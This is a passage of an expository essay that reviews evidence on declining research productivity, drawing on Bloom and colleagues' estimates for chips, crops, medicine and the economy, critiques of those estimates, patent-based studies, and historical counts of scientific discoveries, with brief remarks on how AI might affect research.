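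AI needs no schooling, but that alone would not remove duplication, and AI might make it worse. Copies of one model are more alike than any group of people, which fits Tang and Yang's finding that AI agents propose a narrower range of ideas. But a company that runs all the copies could assign them different problems and give them a shared record of failed attempts, which rival human laboratories seldom do. So λ could be higher or lower for AI than for people, and we can't tell which from estimates based on human research.

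### Costlier instruments

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in *Scientific Progress* (1978) that returns to science slow because instruments are limited. Once scientists have found what their equipment can detect, they need more powerful equipment to reach the next layer of phenomena, and each layer costs more than the last. If every layer contains as many important discoveries as the one before but costs ten times as much, returns are logarithmic, as in Cotton-Barratt's law. But in Rescher's account, scientists with the new instrument may find as much in each experiment as their predecessors did.

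The search for chemical elements shows how steeply the effort per discovery can rise. In the seventeenth century, an alchemist discovered phosphorus by working with urine. According to Slate Star Codex, the international team searching for element 117 needed a rare isotope of berkelium that only one site in Tennessee could make. They shipped it to Russia, fixed it to a titanium film, and bombarded it with a specially made isotope of calcium in a particle accelerator in another city. A global group of theorists then analyzed the data and found signs that the element had existed for a few milliseconds.

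Alexander tells this story as an example of low-hanging fruit, meaning that the easy elements are gone. It fits Rescher's account equally well. Physicists have made every element from 93 to 118, so if each atomic number counts as one possibility, the density of discoveries has stayed at 100 per cent and only the cost of searching has risen. Density has fallen sharply if each accelerator collision counts as a possibility instead. Whether discoveries have become rarer or just more expensive therefore depends on the unit of search, which forecasters have to choose before they can compare fields.

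With the unit fixed, laboratory records could show whether costs have risen because instruments are more expensive or because discoveries are rarer. If an experiment with the new machine yields as much as one with the old machine did but costs ten times more, the instruments explain the rise. If experiments cost the same but yield less, discoveries have become rarer. A sudden drop in the price of an instrument would also help distinguish the two causes, because it should revive a field held back by cost but do little for one that had run out of discoveries.

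Cotton-Barratt objects that Rescher's explanation applies only in fairly restricted domains. It fits particle physics, where new results often require higher energies, but not pure mathematics, where a proof may need no apparatus. So it can't be the general reason for slowing returns, even if it is the main reason in some sciences.

AI would reduce this cost least directly. An AI physicist would need the same berkelium and accelerator time as a human one. It could choose experiments more carefully or design cheaper equipment, but someone would still have to build and run the equipment, which limits how much automated research can speed up. AI would help most where the experiment is itself a computation, though the large computer it needs can also be expensive.

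## Measured research productivity in chips, crops, medicine and the whole economy

Thinning, duplication, longer training and costlier instruments all reduce what researchers achieve with a given effort. Bloom and colleagues measured the combined effect in several industries and in the US economy as a whole. They conclude that research effort has risen substantially while research productivity has declined sharply. The figures below come from their 2017 working paper. They reached the same conclusion in the revised version, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020.

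"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" tests an assumption of Romer's model, that a constant number of researchers can improve a technology by the same percentage every year. If that were true, research productivity would stay constant.

### Effective researchers

Most of their data are research budgets. They convert each budget into a number of effective researchers by dividing it by the average earnings of American men with at least four years of college. If those earnings average $50,000 a year, a budget of $10 million counts as 200 effective researchers, even if half of the money is spent on equipment.

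Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by wages instead of prices because wages rise as an economy grows. If a country with a fixed population always spent 3 per cent of its growing income on research, its budget would rise faster than inflation but would always pay for about the same number of people. Dividing by wages also allows for differences in talent, since less able researchers presumably earn less. But as more people go to college, the average graduate may become less able, which would hold down the average wage and make research effort look larger than it is. Bloom and colleagues repeated the calculations with output per person in place of the wage and got similar results.

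### The whole economy

For the US economy, the measure of progress is growth in total factor productivity, and the measure of effort is investment in intellectual property, which is mostly research and development but also includes software, books, music and films. In the table, the 1930s equal 1.

| | 1930s | 2000–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort | 1 | 23 |
| Growth rate of total factor productivity | 1 | 0.56 |
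| Research productivity (growth divided by effort) | 1 | 0.024 |

Research productivity therefore fell to one forty-first of its original level, or by about 5 per cent a year. At that rate it halves every 13 years, so the country must double its research effort in that time to keep growing at the same pace. Almost all the decline comes from the rise in effort, since growth slowed by less than half.

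Research productivity fell much faster before the 1980s than after. It fell about fivefold between the 1930s and the 1960s, nearly fivefold again by the 1980s, and 1.7-fold between the 1980s and the 2000s.

A national total can mislead, however. Suppose an economy has 100 researchers working on 10 products, and each product improves by 2 per cent a year. Later it has 1,000 researchers working on 100 products, which also improve by 2 per cent a year. Each product still has ten researchers, but research productivity for the whole economy has fallen by nine-tenths. Several economists proposed this explanation in the late 1990s, and Bloom and colleagues tested it by looking at individual products.

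### Chips and crops

For computer chips, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" adds up the relevant research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers. Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. The paper assumes that chip density grew at a steady 35 per cent a year, so research productivity fell to an eighteenth of its 1971 level, or by 6.8 per cent a year.

The measured decline in research productivity depends on how much of each company's research was about chips, which Bloom and colleagues estimated from its patents. It ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on the method. For Intel alone it is 347-fold, but Intel was a young company in 1971, with only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research, so most of the increase in its research reflects its growth from that small start. That is a more likely explanation than the possibility, raised on the blog Nintil,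 that some companies had become worse at finding ideas. A more serious risk is that the data miss early companies that later disappeared, which would exaggerate the rise in research effort. Bloom and colleagues included firms such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor to reduce that risk.

For crops, the measure of progress is the percentage growth in yield per acre on American farms. The narrow measure of effort covers breeding and genetic modification, and the broad one adds crop protection, such as herbicides and pesticides. The table gives the changes between 1969 and 2009.

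| Crop | Effort (narrow) | Research productivity (narrow) | Effort (broad) | Research productivity (broad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | up 23-fold | down 52-fold | up 5.3-fold | down 12-fold |
| Soybeans | up 23-fold | down 19-fold | up 7.3-fold | down 5.8-fold |
| Cotton | up 11-fold | down 3.8-fold | up 1.7-fold | up 1.7-fold |
| Wheat | up 6.1-fold | down 12-fold | up 2.0-fold | down 3.8-fold |

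Yield growth slowed for crops where research productivity fell by more than research effort rose. It roughly halved for corn and wheat. Yield growth rose by about a quarter for soybeans and nearly tripled for cotton, which is why research productivity for cotton rose on the broad measure.

### Medicine

The number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approves each year shows little trend, while drug companies' research effort rose ninefold between 1970 and 2015. New drugs per effective researcher fell 11-fold by 2007, then recovered to about a fifth of their original level by 2014.

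A count of drugs treats a minor treatment for allergies and a cure for a common cancer alike. Bloom and colleagues therefore also estimated how many years of life people gained as fewer of them died of a given disease:

**years saved per person = share of deaths from the disease × years lost per death × percentage fall in its death rate**

If a disease causes a quarter of all deaths, each person who dies of it loses 12 years of life, and its death rate falls by 2 per cent, the gain is 0.06 years per person, or 60 years per thousand people. One measure of research effort is the number of scientific publications about the disease, and a second counts only those that report clinical trials.

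| Disease | Period | Publications | Years saved per publication | Clinical trials | Years saved per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 1975–2006 | up 3.5-fold | down 1.2-fold | up 14-fold | down 4.8-fold |
| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | up 5.9-fold | down 8.2-fold | up 16-fold | down 23-fold |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | up 5.1-fold | down 5.3-fold | up 24-fold | down 25-fold |

Research productivity for cancer rose until the mid-1980s and then fell. In 1985, each published trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, but by 2006 the figure was just over one. Cancer research may have become easier before it became harder, as one would expect in a field that finds new lines of research and then gradually exhausts them.

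These are the weakest case studies, because publications are a poor measure of effort. If scientists now divide the same work into more papers, the years saved per paper will fall even though research is no harder.

### Companies

Three industries might be unusual, so Bloom and colleagues also looked at publicly traded companies that report research spending. They used growth in sales, stock-market value, employment or sales per worker as a sign of successful innovation. Among the 469 companies they could follow over three decades, research effort rose 3.8-fold on average and research productivity, measured by sales growth, fell 9.2-fold. Research productivity rose in only 12 per cent of the companies.

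They left out decades in which a company shrank, reasoning that its innovations can't have caused the shrinkage. Including those decades and treating growth below 1 per cent as 1 per cent still gives a 7.9-fold decline in research productivity. A harder problem is that companies tend to grow more slowly as they get older and larger, so following the same companies for decades would show some decline even if ideas were as easy to find as before.

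### Estimates of β

The exponent β in the idea production function compares the fall in research productivity with the growth of the technology. Bloom and colleagues calculate it, with λ set to 1, as

**β = annual percentage fall in research productivity / annual percentage growth of the technology**

For chips this is 7/35, or 0.2. The last column shows how much more effort it takes to sustain the same percentage growth once the technology has doubled. Where the table gives two figures for a crop, the first uses the narrow measure of effort.

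| Field | β | Effort needed after one doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 1.15 times |
| Companies, by measure of growth | 0.9 to 1.8 | 1.9 to 3.5 times |
| Whole US economy | 3.4 | 11 times |
| Cotton | 2.5 or −0.9 | 5.7 or 0.5 times |
| Soybeans | 6.3 or 3.8 | 79 or 14 times |
| Wheat | 6.8 or 3.7 | 111 or 13 times |
| Corn | 7.2 or 4.5 | 147 or 23 times |

The published 2020 version lowers the estimate of β for the whole economy to 3.1. Bloom and colleagues give no β for medicine because they did not measure medical progress in percentages.

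Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, yet chips have by far the lowest β apart from the negative estimate for cotton. Productivity in chips fell 18-fold while the transistor count doubled about 21 times, whereas corn yields did not double between 1969 and 2009. Bloom and colleagues attribute the rapid decline in chips to research growing faster there than anywhere else in the economy. Their figures don't quite support this, since the narrow measure of research effort grew by nearly 8 per cent a year for corn and soybeans. Chips stand out more for how much progress the research produced than for how fast research effort grew.

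### When the unit matters

Brad DeLong, in the Equitable Growth commentary, and Scott Alexander both questioned the choice of percentage growth as the benchmark. The most detailed version of this objection comes from Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. They calculate that if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors instead of a fixed percentage, research productivity in chips rose 64,197-fold between 1971 and 2014 instead of falling 18-fold. (The smooth curve used earlier in the discussion of Moore's law gives an even larger rise.)

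Whether the choice of unit changes the answer depends on β. Absolute gains per researcher rise as the technology advances if β is below 1, and fall if it is above 1. The estimated β for chips is far below 1, so the two units give opposite results. For companies it is close to 1, so their absolute gains per researcher stayed roughly steady.

Research productivity fell for most crops and for the whole economy, whether growth is measured in percentages or in absolute amounts. Corn yields grew by about three-quarters between 1969 and 2009, so the 52-fold decline in percentage terms is about a 30-fold decline in bushels gained per researcher. Total factor productivity roughly tripled between the 1930s and the 2000s, so the economy's 41-fold decline in research productivity is about 14-fold in absolute terms. The choice of unit makes a huge difference only where the technology has improved enormously.

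Guzey and colleagues also accuse the paper of inconsistency. It measures progress in percentages for chips and crops but in years for life expectancy, even though crop yields, like life expectancy, have grown in nearly a straight line. They suspect that Bloom and colleagues chose whichever unit made past progress look steady. If the choice of unit makes output steady, measured productivity depends only on the number of researchers and falls whenever that number rises.

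Bloom and colleagues defend measuring medical progress in years of life. They note that the life expectancy of women in the longest-lived country has risen by a steady 2.4 years per decade since 1840, while incomes have grown at a steady percentage rate. This argument is reasonable, but Guzey and colleagues are right that using years makes the medical results hard to compare with the others.

The criticism that the pace of progress can't affect the results is correct for chips, where Bloom and colleagues assumed constant growth. It is wrong for crops, because there they used the actual growth rates, which is why research productivity fell by more than effort rose in corn and by less in soybeans.

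For medicine, Guzey and colleagues measure research productivity using two other units. If each idea raises life expectancy by a fixed percentage, productivity fell 1.9-fold. If life expectancy rises only as the logarithm of the number of ideas, productivity rose 1.2-fold between 1975 and 2006. They prefer the logarithm because the risk of death climbs steeply with age, so each additional year of life should take more ideas than the last. But they thereby accept that further gains are harder to achieve, and they build that difficulty into the definition of an idea instead of counting it as lower productivity.

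### Old fields and new ones

A second criticism is that research productivity does fall within a field, but that this tells us little about discovery in general. Guzey and colleagues write that if Bloom and colleagues had lived a century or two earlier, they would have studied mechanical gears, relays or vacuum tubes. Improvements to all of these eventually became harder to find, but the transistor made them obsolete. In an interview that Guzey and colleagues quote, Nicholas Bloom calls it "pretty obvious" that individual areas slow down, and says the question is whether enough new fields arrive to offset this.

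The figures for the whole economy address that question because they include the benefits of every new field. If new fields had made up for the decline in old ones, total growth would have risen along with total research. Guzey and colleagues reply that total factor productivity is a terrible measure of innovation. Bloom and colleagues accept that some productivity growth may reflect changes in how well companies use existing resources, but argue that reasonable corrections would not change the basic result.

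The case studies and the national figures partly make up for each other's weaknesses. Research productivity fell within corn alone, which a growing number of products can't explain. It also fell across the whole economy, where the exhaustion of old fields can't be the cause. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that all the additional research might still have gone into improving existing products, while a constant number of researchers kept inventing new ones at a constant rate. They consider this unlikely, because a growing economy with steady returns to inventing new products should draw more people into that work.

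### Patents per research dollar

All of the estimates except the count of new drugs infer the number of ideas from how much something improved. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) asked separately whether research still produces ideas and whether ideas still produce growth. They used patents to measure ideas and linked them to US Census Bureau records of private companies from 1977 to 2021. The patent data stop in 2016 because many later applications were still awaiting a decision.

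Companies in the Census Bureau's research surveys obtained about 1.5 times as many patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research at the end of the period as at the start. Asterisk magazine, describing an April 2025 version of the paper, also reported a 50 per cent increase but said the ratio varied too much for Fort and colleagues to be confident of any rise. The safer conclusion is that patents per dollar did not fall. Fort and colleagues adjust spending for consumer prices, which they consider cautious. The rise would have been larger if they had divided by skilled workers' wages, as Bloom and colleagues did.

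Among publicly traded companies, by contrast, patents per dollar ended the period lower than they began. These companies' share of US patents fell from 63 to 55 per cent. Manufacturers' share fell from more than 70 per cent to 30, as the share held by companies in information, management and professional services grew. Earlier studies that found a decline may therefore have measured a shrinking, unrepresentative part of American invention. The company results of Bloom and colleagues are weaker evidence for the same reason, since they rely on the same publicly traded companies.

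Fort and colleagues then compared each company with itself over time. In the late 1970s, a company that increased its research by 10 per cent received about 2.5 per cent more patents. In the 2010s, the same increase led to nearly 5 per cent more. Returns to additional research within a company still diminish, but less steeply than before.

They also estimated how many patents the average company obtained in each five-year period, after adjusting for how much research it did. This may be the best test of whether the supply of ideas is dwindling, because that would affect every company. They found a significant long-run decline in only 2 of 18 versions of the analysis, although one of the two was the most direct version, which compares patents with research spending. These trends are weak evidence for either side. The estimated effect of research also changes over time, so the trend depends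 on whether research is measured in dollars or in millions of dollars.

### Breakthrough patents

Companies could keep up their patent numbers by patenting smaller ideas. Fort and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with citations from other companies' patents and with breakthrough patents. They identify breakthroughs with the text-comparison method of Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, which gives a patent a high score if its text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. After subtracting the average score for each year, Fort and colleagues count the top 5 per cent of all patents since 1836 as breakthroughs. According to Asterisk, these include the elevator, the typewriter, the telephone and frozen foods.

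Breakthroughs per research dollar surged as personal computers and the internet spread, then fell, but ended the period above where they started. Asterisk, citing the 2025 version of the paper by Fort and colleagues, reported that they had tripled since 1977. In the 2026 version, Fort and colleagues stress the rise and fall instead. Their figures stop in 2011 because the method needs several years of later patents for comparison.

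Subtracting the yearly average removes changes that affect all patents, such as shifts in legal language, but it would also remove any general decline in originality. The measure shows how many patents stand out from others of the same year, not whether the average patent is as original as it was in 1977.

Manufacturers' share of the breakthroughs also fell, from 73 per cent to 12 per cent, and by the 2010s companies in the information sector produced 37 per cent. Fort and colleagues suggest that a new technology brings a burst of ideas that levels off as the field matures. This is consistent with Bloom and colleagues' finding that returns decline within each field. The two groups disagree about whether new fields make up for that decline.

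### Whether patents measure ideas

Legal changes complicate Charles Jones's counts, and patents also miss inventions that companies keep secret. If companies now patent a larger share of what they invent, patents per dollar will rise without any increase in invention. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas. They also linked a slightly smaller share of patents to companies in the later years, which would make their estimates too low.

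The two studies also define an idea differently. Bloom and colleagues count a fixed percentage improvement as one idea, while the other study counts each patent as one, whatever it contributes. Suppose 100 researchers obtain 10 patents a year and each patent improves a technology by 0.2 per cent, for total growth of 2 per cent. Later, 300 researchers obtain 30 patents a year, but each adds only 0.067 per cent. Patents per researcher haven't changed, but it takes three times as many researchers to produce the same 2 per cent growth, so research productivity as Bloom and colleagues measure it has fallen to a third of its earlier level. Both studies would be correct about this field, which behaves much like Charles Jones's model of recipes.

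A steady number of patents per dollar also doesn't support Romer's model, in which patents per researcher should rise as fast as the total number of past patents. Fort and colleagues accept that, based on their results, more research should produce more patents but won't necessarily make the stock of patents grow by a higher percentage.

They answer doubts about quality by looking at growth. If patents had become trivial, companies that obtained more of them should no longer do better than others. In fact the connection strengthened. A company whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster had 1.2 points more growth in sales per worker between 1977 and 1982, and 3.7 points more between 2012 and 2017. (Both figures are for five-year growth.)

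This is good evidence that patents still accompany something valuable, though successful companies may simply file more of them. It is weaker evidence about the value of each patent, because it compares percentage growth. A 10 per cent increase means 10 more patents for a company with 100, but 100 more for a company with 1,000. The connection could therefore stay the same, or even strengthen, while each patent contributed less.

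### Growth that fails after the invention

If research still produces ideas and ideas still accompany growth, something else must explain why growth has not risen with research. Fort and colleagues estimate that growth in patents accounts for 19 of the 70 percentage points of sales growth at patenting companies between 1977 and 2017. The contribution was positive in every five-year period, but after the early 2000s other influences increasingly held growth down. The researchers suggest that companies may have become better at keeping rivals from using their ideas. Companies have also moved production abroad, and the data cover only sales by establishments in the United States.

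Asterisk blames markets. It cites Decker and colleagues, who found that productivity within companies had grown as fast as before, but that less productive companies had gained market share from more productive ones. It also cites Akcigit and Ates, who attribute most of the decline in competition to lagging companies no longer catching up with leaders. A similar failure could affect the crop figures. If plant breeders produced better seeds but farmers didn't buy them, yields would stagnate even though the research had succeeded.

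Asterisk also cites a fall in the average patent's value, as measured by share prices, and concludes that markets reward good technology less than they used to. But investors would also pay less for a patent if the idea behind it were worth less, so share prices can't be used to distinguish weaker market rewards from weaker ideas.

Market failures since 1980 may well have slowed growth, but they can't explain the fall in research productivity over the previous fifty years. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity in the whole economy fell about 24-fold between the 1930s and the 1980s, far more than it has since. Fort and colleagues found that patents per dollar held up, but their data begin in 1977, after most of the decline.

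Fort and colleagues cite another explanation, from Ekerdt and Wu (2024): as research expands, it draws in people less suited to it. Average productivity then falls while the expansion lasts, even if ideas are no scarcer. Bloom and colleagues' use of wages should correct for some of this, but only if pay closely follows research ability.

Fort and colleagues also criticise the way economists estimate β. If each field and period can have its own β, the equation will fit any combination of effort and growth, so a good fit doesn't confirm that a growing stock of knowledge makes discovery harder. A stronger test would estimate β in one period and use it to predict the next.

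### From research productivity to discovery density

Estimating discovery density requires a count of discoveries, and only two of these measures count anything like that. New drugs per effective researcher fell about fivefold, and patents per research dollar rose by about half. The figures for chips, crops, companies and the whole economy are based on growth rates, so they would show a decline if discoveries became rarer or if each discovery brought a smaller percentage improvement.

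Even counts of patents and drugs compare discoveries with money spent rather than with possibilities examined. If better tools let a dollar of research examine three times as many possibilities as in 1977, a 50 per cent rise in patents per dollar would mean that the density of patentable ideas had halved. In drug research, the count could instead make discoveries look rarer than they are. If each trial costs five times as much as it did in 1970, companies would get a fifth as many drugs per dollar even if the same share of candidates succeeded.

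To separate the speed of search from the density of discoveries, we need records of what researchers tried as well as what they found, such as the number of compounds a company tested for each drug it brought to market. Sugar cane breeders in Barbados recorded how many seedlings it took to get each new variety, so their figures are better evidence about density than a national research budget is.

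## Counting scientific discoveries over time

Nobody has kept records like the sugar cane breeders' for science as a whole, so historians and statisticians have counted discoveries year by year and compared the count with the growth of science. These counts test Chollet's claim that progress is linear despite exponentially growing resources, but the result depends heavily on who decides which discoveries are important.

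Growth in resources is the better established half of the claim. According to Pendlebury's *Science's Go-Go Growth*, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price found in 1963 that the number of journals had doubled every 10 to 15 years since the early eighteenth century. Price expected this growth to end, since otherwise there would eventually be more scientists than people, but it hadn't ended by the early 2000s. *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science* (Milojević, 2015) cites estimates that the number of articles doubles every 9 to 15 years.

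A single field can behave differently. In a 1951 study, Price found that the literature of one field doubled every 11.8 years from 1760 to about 1880, then grew by a roughly constant number of papers a year. A steady flow of discoveries in that field after 1880 would not be evidence of diminishing returns, because the output of papers was steady too. Testing the claim therefore requires figures on effort for the same field and years as the count of discoveries.

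### First-rate discoveries

Nicholas Rescher made the best-known case for linear progress in *Scientific Progress* (1978). According to Cotton-Barratt, he started from the observation that the number of first-rate discoveries had grown linearly with time, and deduced logarithmic returns. Rescher therefore forecast that once the economy, and with it research budgets, stopped growing, science would continue to slow down but never stop.

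He claimed linear growth over time only for first-rate findings. In his scheme, their number grows as the logarithm of total output, *Q*. The number of findings that meet a lower standard grows as a power of *Q*, and the power gets smaller as the standard rises. The table applies this scheme to a literature that doubles every 15 years, and so grows about a hundredfold in a century.

| Standard | Findings grow as | Increase over a century | Doubling time |
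|---|---|---|---|
| Everything published | *Q* | 100 times | 15 years |
| Moderate | *Q*^(3/4) | 32 times | 20 years |
| High | *Q*^(1/2) | 10 times | 30 years |
| First-rate | log *Q* | a fixed number more | none, since the yearly number is constant |

By Rescher's own account, progress is linear only if we count just the most important discoveries. Including slightly less important ones would show exponential growth over the same period. The standard for a first-rate discovery may also change over time, because historians judge each discovery by comparing it with others. A historian who gives every half-century the same number of pages will find about as many first-rate discoveries in each.

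*Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (Wagner-Döbler, 2001) comes closest to a direct test. It used data on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics, counting first-rate contributors rather than discoveries, and found logarithmic returns in mature fields and square-root returns in young ones. It also confirmed that returns grow more slowly at higher levels of quality.

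Where progress grows as the square root of effort, exponentially growing effort produces exponential progress, so only the mature fields behave as Rescher described. Even in those fields, Wagner-Döbler found strong fluctuations in the relation between the logarithm of manpower and the number of first-rate contributors, and took them as a sign that science advances in cycles.

He found that the principle held equally well in physics and mathematics. This supports Cotton-Barratt's objection that more expensive instruments explain slowing returns only in some fields. In mathematics, he found diminishing returns when he counted people, but constant or even increasing returns when he counted new formulas, theorems and axioms from the same century.

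### Species, elements and medicines

Researchers can count some discoveries without judging their importance, because each one adds an entry to a catalogue. Arbesman used three such catalogues. He estimated how easy the discoveries were by assuming that large animals and asteroids are easier to find than small ones, and light elements easier than heavy ones.

| Catalogue | Years | Pace of discovery | Measure of ease | Ease halves every |
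|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammal species | 1760–2003 | about 250 a decade | average body weight | 27 years |
| Chemical elements | 1669–2006 | about 4 a decade | inverse of atomic weight | 93 years |
| Minor planets | 1802–2008 | close to exponential | average diameter | 28 years |

Two of the three totals grew roughly linearly, but the number of known asteroids grew faster and faster, even though asteroids became harder to find about as quickly as mammals did. Increasing difficulty therefore does not by itself make progress linear. There are many more small asteroids than large ones, so each improvement in telescopes brought a larger group within reach.

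Arbesman models discoveries per year as scientific output multiplied by ease, which is equivalent to search speed multiplied by discovery density. If density were proportional to body weight, a steady 250 species a decade would mean that naturalists' search speed had doubled every 27 years. But Arbesman had no data on how many naturalists were looking, and an animal half as heavy is not necessarily half as easy to find. His curves for mammals and elements also account for only about a third of the year-to-year variation in ease.

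The measured rate of discovery depends heavily on what is counted. While chemists added elements at about four a decade, the number of known chemical substances grew exponentially, as Joachim Schummer described in a 1997 study. Compounds are combinations of elements, so their number could grow rapidly even though new elements came slowly. Some lists can also be completed. Anatomists finished the list of major human organs in 1880, when Ivar Sandström discovered the parathyroid gland.

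The US Food and Drug Administration judges new medicines on safety and effectiveness, not importance. The number it approves each year has stayed roughly flat despite the steep rise in research spending. In a review for the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, Matt Clancy points to work by the drug-industry analyst Jack Scannell on the fall in new drugs per dollar. Scannell and colleagues estimated in 2012 that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950.

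They gave several reasons for the decline, and not all of them involve scarcer discoveries. One is that each new drug has to improve on a growing stock of good and often cheap older ones, as in the record-breaking model. Another is that regulators have become more cautious, which makes each trial more expensive without changing how many compounds work. The approval count fits linear progress well, but we can't tell from it how much of the decline thinning caused.

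### Counting concepts in titles

Software can count the subjects that scientists study without anyone having to judge which are important. Milojević did this with the titles of 20 million articles, in physics from 1893 to 2009, astronomy from 1886 to 2010 and biomedicine from 1946 to 2012. Her program splits each title into phrases at punctuation marks and at general words such as "using" or "study", then keeps at most the last three words of each phrase. "Low temperature scanning tunneling microscopy" therefore counts as the concept "scanning tunneling microscopy".

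More papers contain more phrases, so she always compares samples of the same size, 10,000 phrases from about 3,000 articles. She counts the distinct phrases in each sample and calls this number the cognitive extent of the literature. It did not necessarily grow in the same periods as the number of papers. Articles by large teams also had a smaller cognitive extent than the same number of articles by small teams.

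*Freshness and Informativity Weighted Cognitive Extent* (2024) found a similar gap in computational linguistics, where the number of papers in the field's main archive grew exponentially while the number of different concepts per sample grew more slowly. In a 2018 review of research on science, Fortunato and colleagues summed up this kind of evidence by saying that publications grow exponentially but the space of ideas grows only linearly.

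That summary compares two different kinds of quantity. The number of papers is a total, but cognitive extent is the number of different concepts in a sample of 10,000 phrases, so it can never exceed 10,000. If a field has *M* equally common concepts, a random sample of that size will contain about *M*·(1 − e^(−10,000/*M*)) of them.

| Concepts in the field | Different concepts in the sample |
|---|---|
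| 10,000 | 6,320 |
| 20,000 | 7,870 |
| 40,000 | 8,850 |
| 80,000 | 9,400 |

The number of concepts doubles at every step, but the measure rises by less each time. Real concepts are far from equally common, so the actual numbers would differ, but cognitive extent can grow slowly even while the number of concepts grows exponentially. Counting all the concepts would be a better test. Carayol, Lahatte and Llopis counted the different keywords that authors supplied between 1999 and 2013. The number of keywords grew more slowly than exponentially while publications grew exponentially, which supports the claim, though only over 14 years.

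Milojević later extended her count to the whole Web of Science, a large database of journals, for 1900 to 2020. Clancy reports that cognitive extent rose for most of the period, at varying rates, but began to decline after 2005, in what seems to be the longest decline on record. The limits of the measure can't explain an actual fall, so papers have evidently become more alike. Clancy suggests that progress on each idea may have become harder and so take more papers. Scientists may also be crowding into the same subjects, in which case other subjects could still hold plenty of discoveries.

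### Prizes and reputations

Cauwels and Sornette (2020) counted people instead, taking the names of exceptional physicists and life scientists since 1750 from two reference works, one of them Isaac Asimov's *Chronology of Science and Discovery*. The number of these scientists as a share of the population rose until about 1950 and has fallen since. However, the compilers of the reference works decided who was exceptional. The population also grew quickly after 1950, so even a constant number of exceptional scientists would have been a falling share of it.

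Cauwels and Sornette's sources end in 2008, when scientists who made a discovery in the 1990s may not yet have been famous. The two try to correct for late recognition, but any correction has to assume that today's discoveries will take about as long to be recognized as earlier ones did. Clancy adds that scientists increasingly work in teams, which makes it harder to credit an idea to one person.

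Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen surveyed scientists for *Science Is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck* (2018), the article that Chollet cites. They showed physicists, chemists and life scientists pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries in their own field and asked which was more important. From the answers they worked out how often scientists would rate a discovery from one decade above one from another.

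Physicists preferred discoveries made from the 1910s through the 1930s, when quantum mechanics took shape. In chemistry and medicine, discoveries from the second half of the twentieth century were rated higher than those from the first, but there was no clear upward trend within the second half. Although science had grown enormously, Collison and Nielsen concluded that the most important breakthroughs were arriving at a nearly constant rate.

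The survey can't show whether the rate of discovery has changed, because each field gets at most one Nobel Prize a year, shared by no more than three people. If the 1980s produced ten times as many discoveries of a given importance as the 1920s, most of them would go without a prize and be left out of the survey. The survey does measure the importance of the winning discoveries, which should have risen if there were ten times as many to choose from, unless importance has a ceiling or the committees can't pick out the best. Flat ratings are therefore some evidence that outstanding discoveries have become rarer relative to the size of science. This evidence is weaker because the respondents learned the older discoveries from textbooks that present them as the foundations of the subject.

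Before the 1970s, nearly 90 per cent of the papers behind Nobel Prizes had appeared in the 20 years before the award, according to Clancy's calculations, but the figure is now closer to 50 per cent. The longer wait could mean that recent work is less impressive, but it could equally mean that good discoveries are being made faster than a fixed number of prizes can recognise them. If a field made three prizeworthy discoveries every two years and the committee honoured one a year, oldest first, then after 60 years it would be honouring work that was 20 years old, and the queue would still be growing. Committees do make exceptions for recent work, as they did in 2020 for the gene-editing method CRISPR, which was less than ten years old.

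The prizes also reflect the fields of science as Alfred Nobel saw them, so there is no prize for computer science or geology. Discoveries in newer fields count only when a committee fits them into an existing category. In 2024, for example, the physics prize went to work on neural networks, and half of the chemistry prize went to the makers of AlphaFold. Even with such exceptions, a count of prizes would miss many discoveries in new fields and make science as a whole look slower than it is.

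### Disruptive papers and missing references

Citations make it possible to assess millions of papers instead of a few hundred prizes. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time*, used an index of whether later work builds on a paper alone or also on the work that came before it. Take all later papers that cite the paper or anything in its reference list. Let *i* be the number that cite only the paper, *j* the number that cite both the paper and its references, and *k* the number that cite only the references. Then

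**disruption = (i − j) / (i + j + k)**

The index runs from −1 to 1. A paper that makes its predecessors obsolete scores close to 1, because later authors cite it but not the work it cites. Park and colleagues calculated the index for 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, using citations from the first five years. Between 1945 and 2010 the average for papers fell by more than 90 per cent in every broad field. The number of highly disruptive works stayed nearly constant while the total rose steeply, which is very close to Rescher's claim about first-rate discoveries.

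*Dataset Artefacts Are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) attributes the decline to faulty data. If a database has no references for a paper, *j* and *k* are zero and the paper automatically scores 1, the maximum. Suppose ten later papers cite only the paper (*i*), two cite both it and its references (*j*), and 28 cite only its references (*k*). The paper scores 8/40, or 0.2. If the database has lost the reference list, all twelve citing papers count towards *i*, and the score becomes 1.

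Such gaps are more common in older records. If papers with complete records always averaged 0.05, and the share with missing references fell from 20 per cent to 2 per cent, the overall average would fall from 0.24 to 0.07 without any change in science. Holst and colleagues checked original documents and found that most of the papers and patents recorded as having no references did have them. They also report that a plotting error left these works out of the published charts of the index, although the averages included them.

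Park and colleagues replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025). They excluded the works without references, used their critics' preferred data and index, and still found a statistically significant decline, which they consider large enough to matter. They add that their critics' own regression also shows a decline, and that their critics' database has almost three times as many papers without references as the original database.

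So the two groups disagree mainly about how much of the decline remains after the faulty records are removed. With tens of millions of papers, even a very small decline can be statistically significant, which makes the original figure of more than 90 per cent unsafe to rely on.

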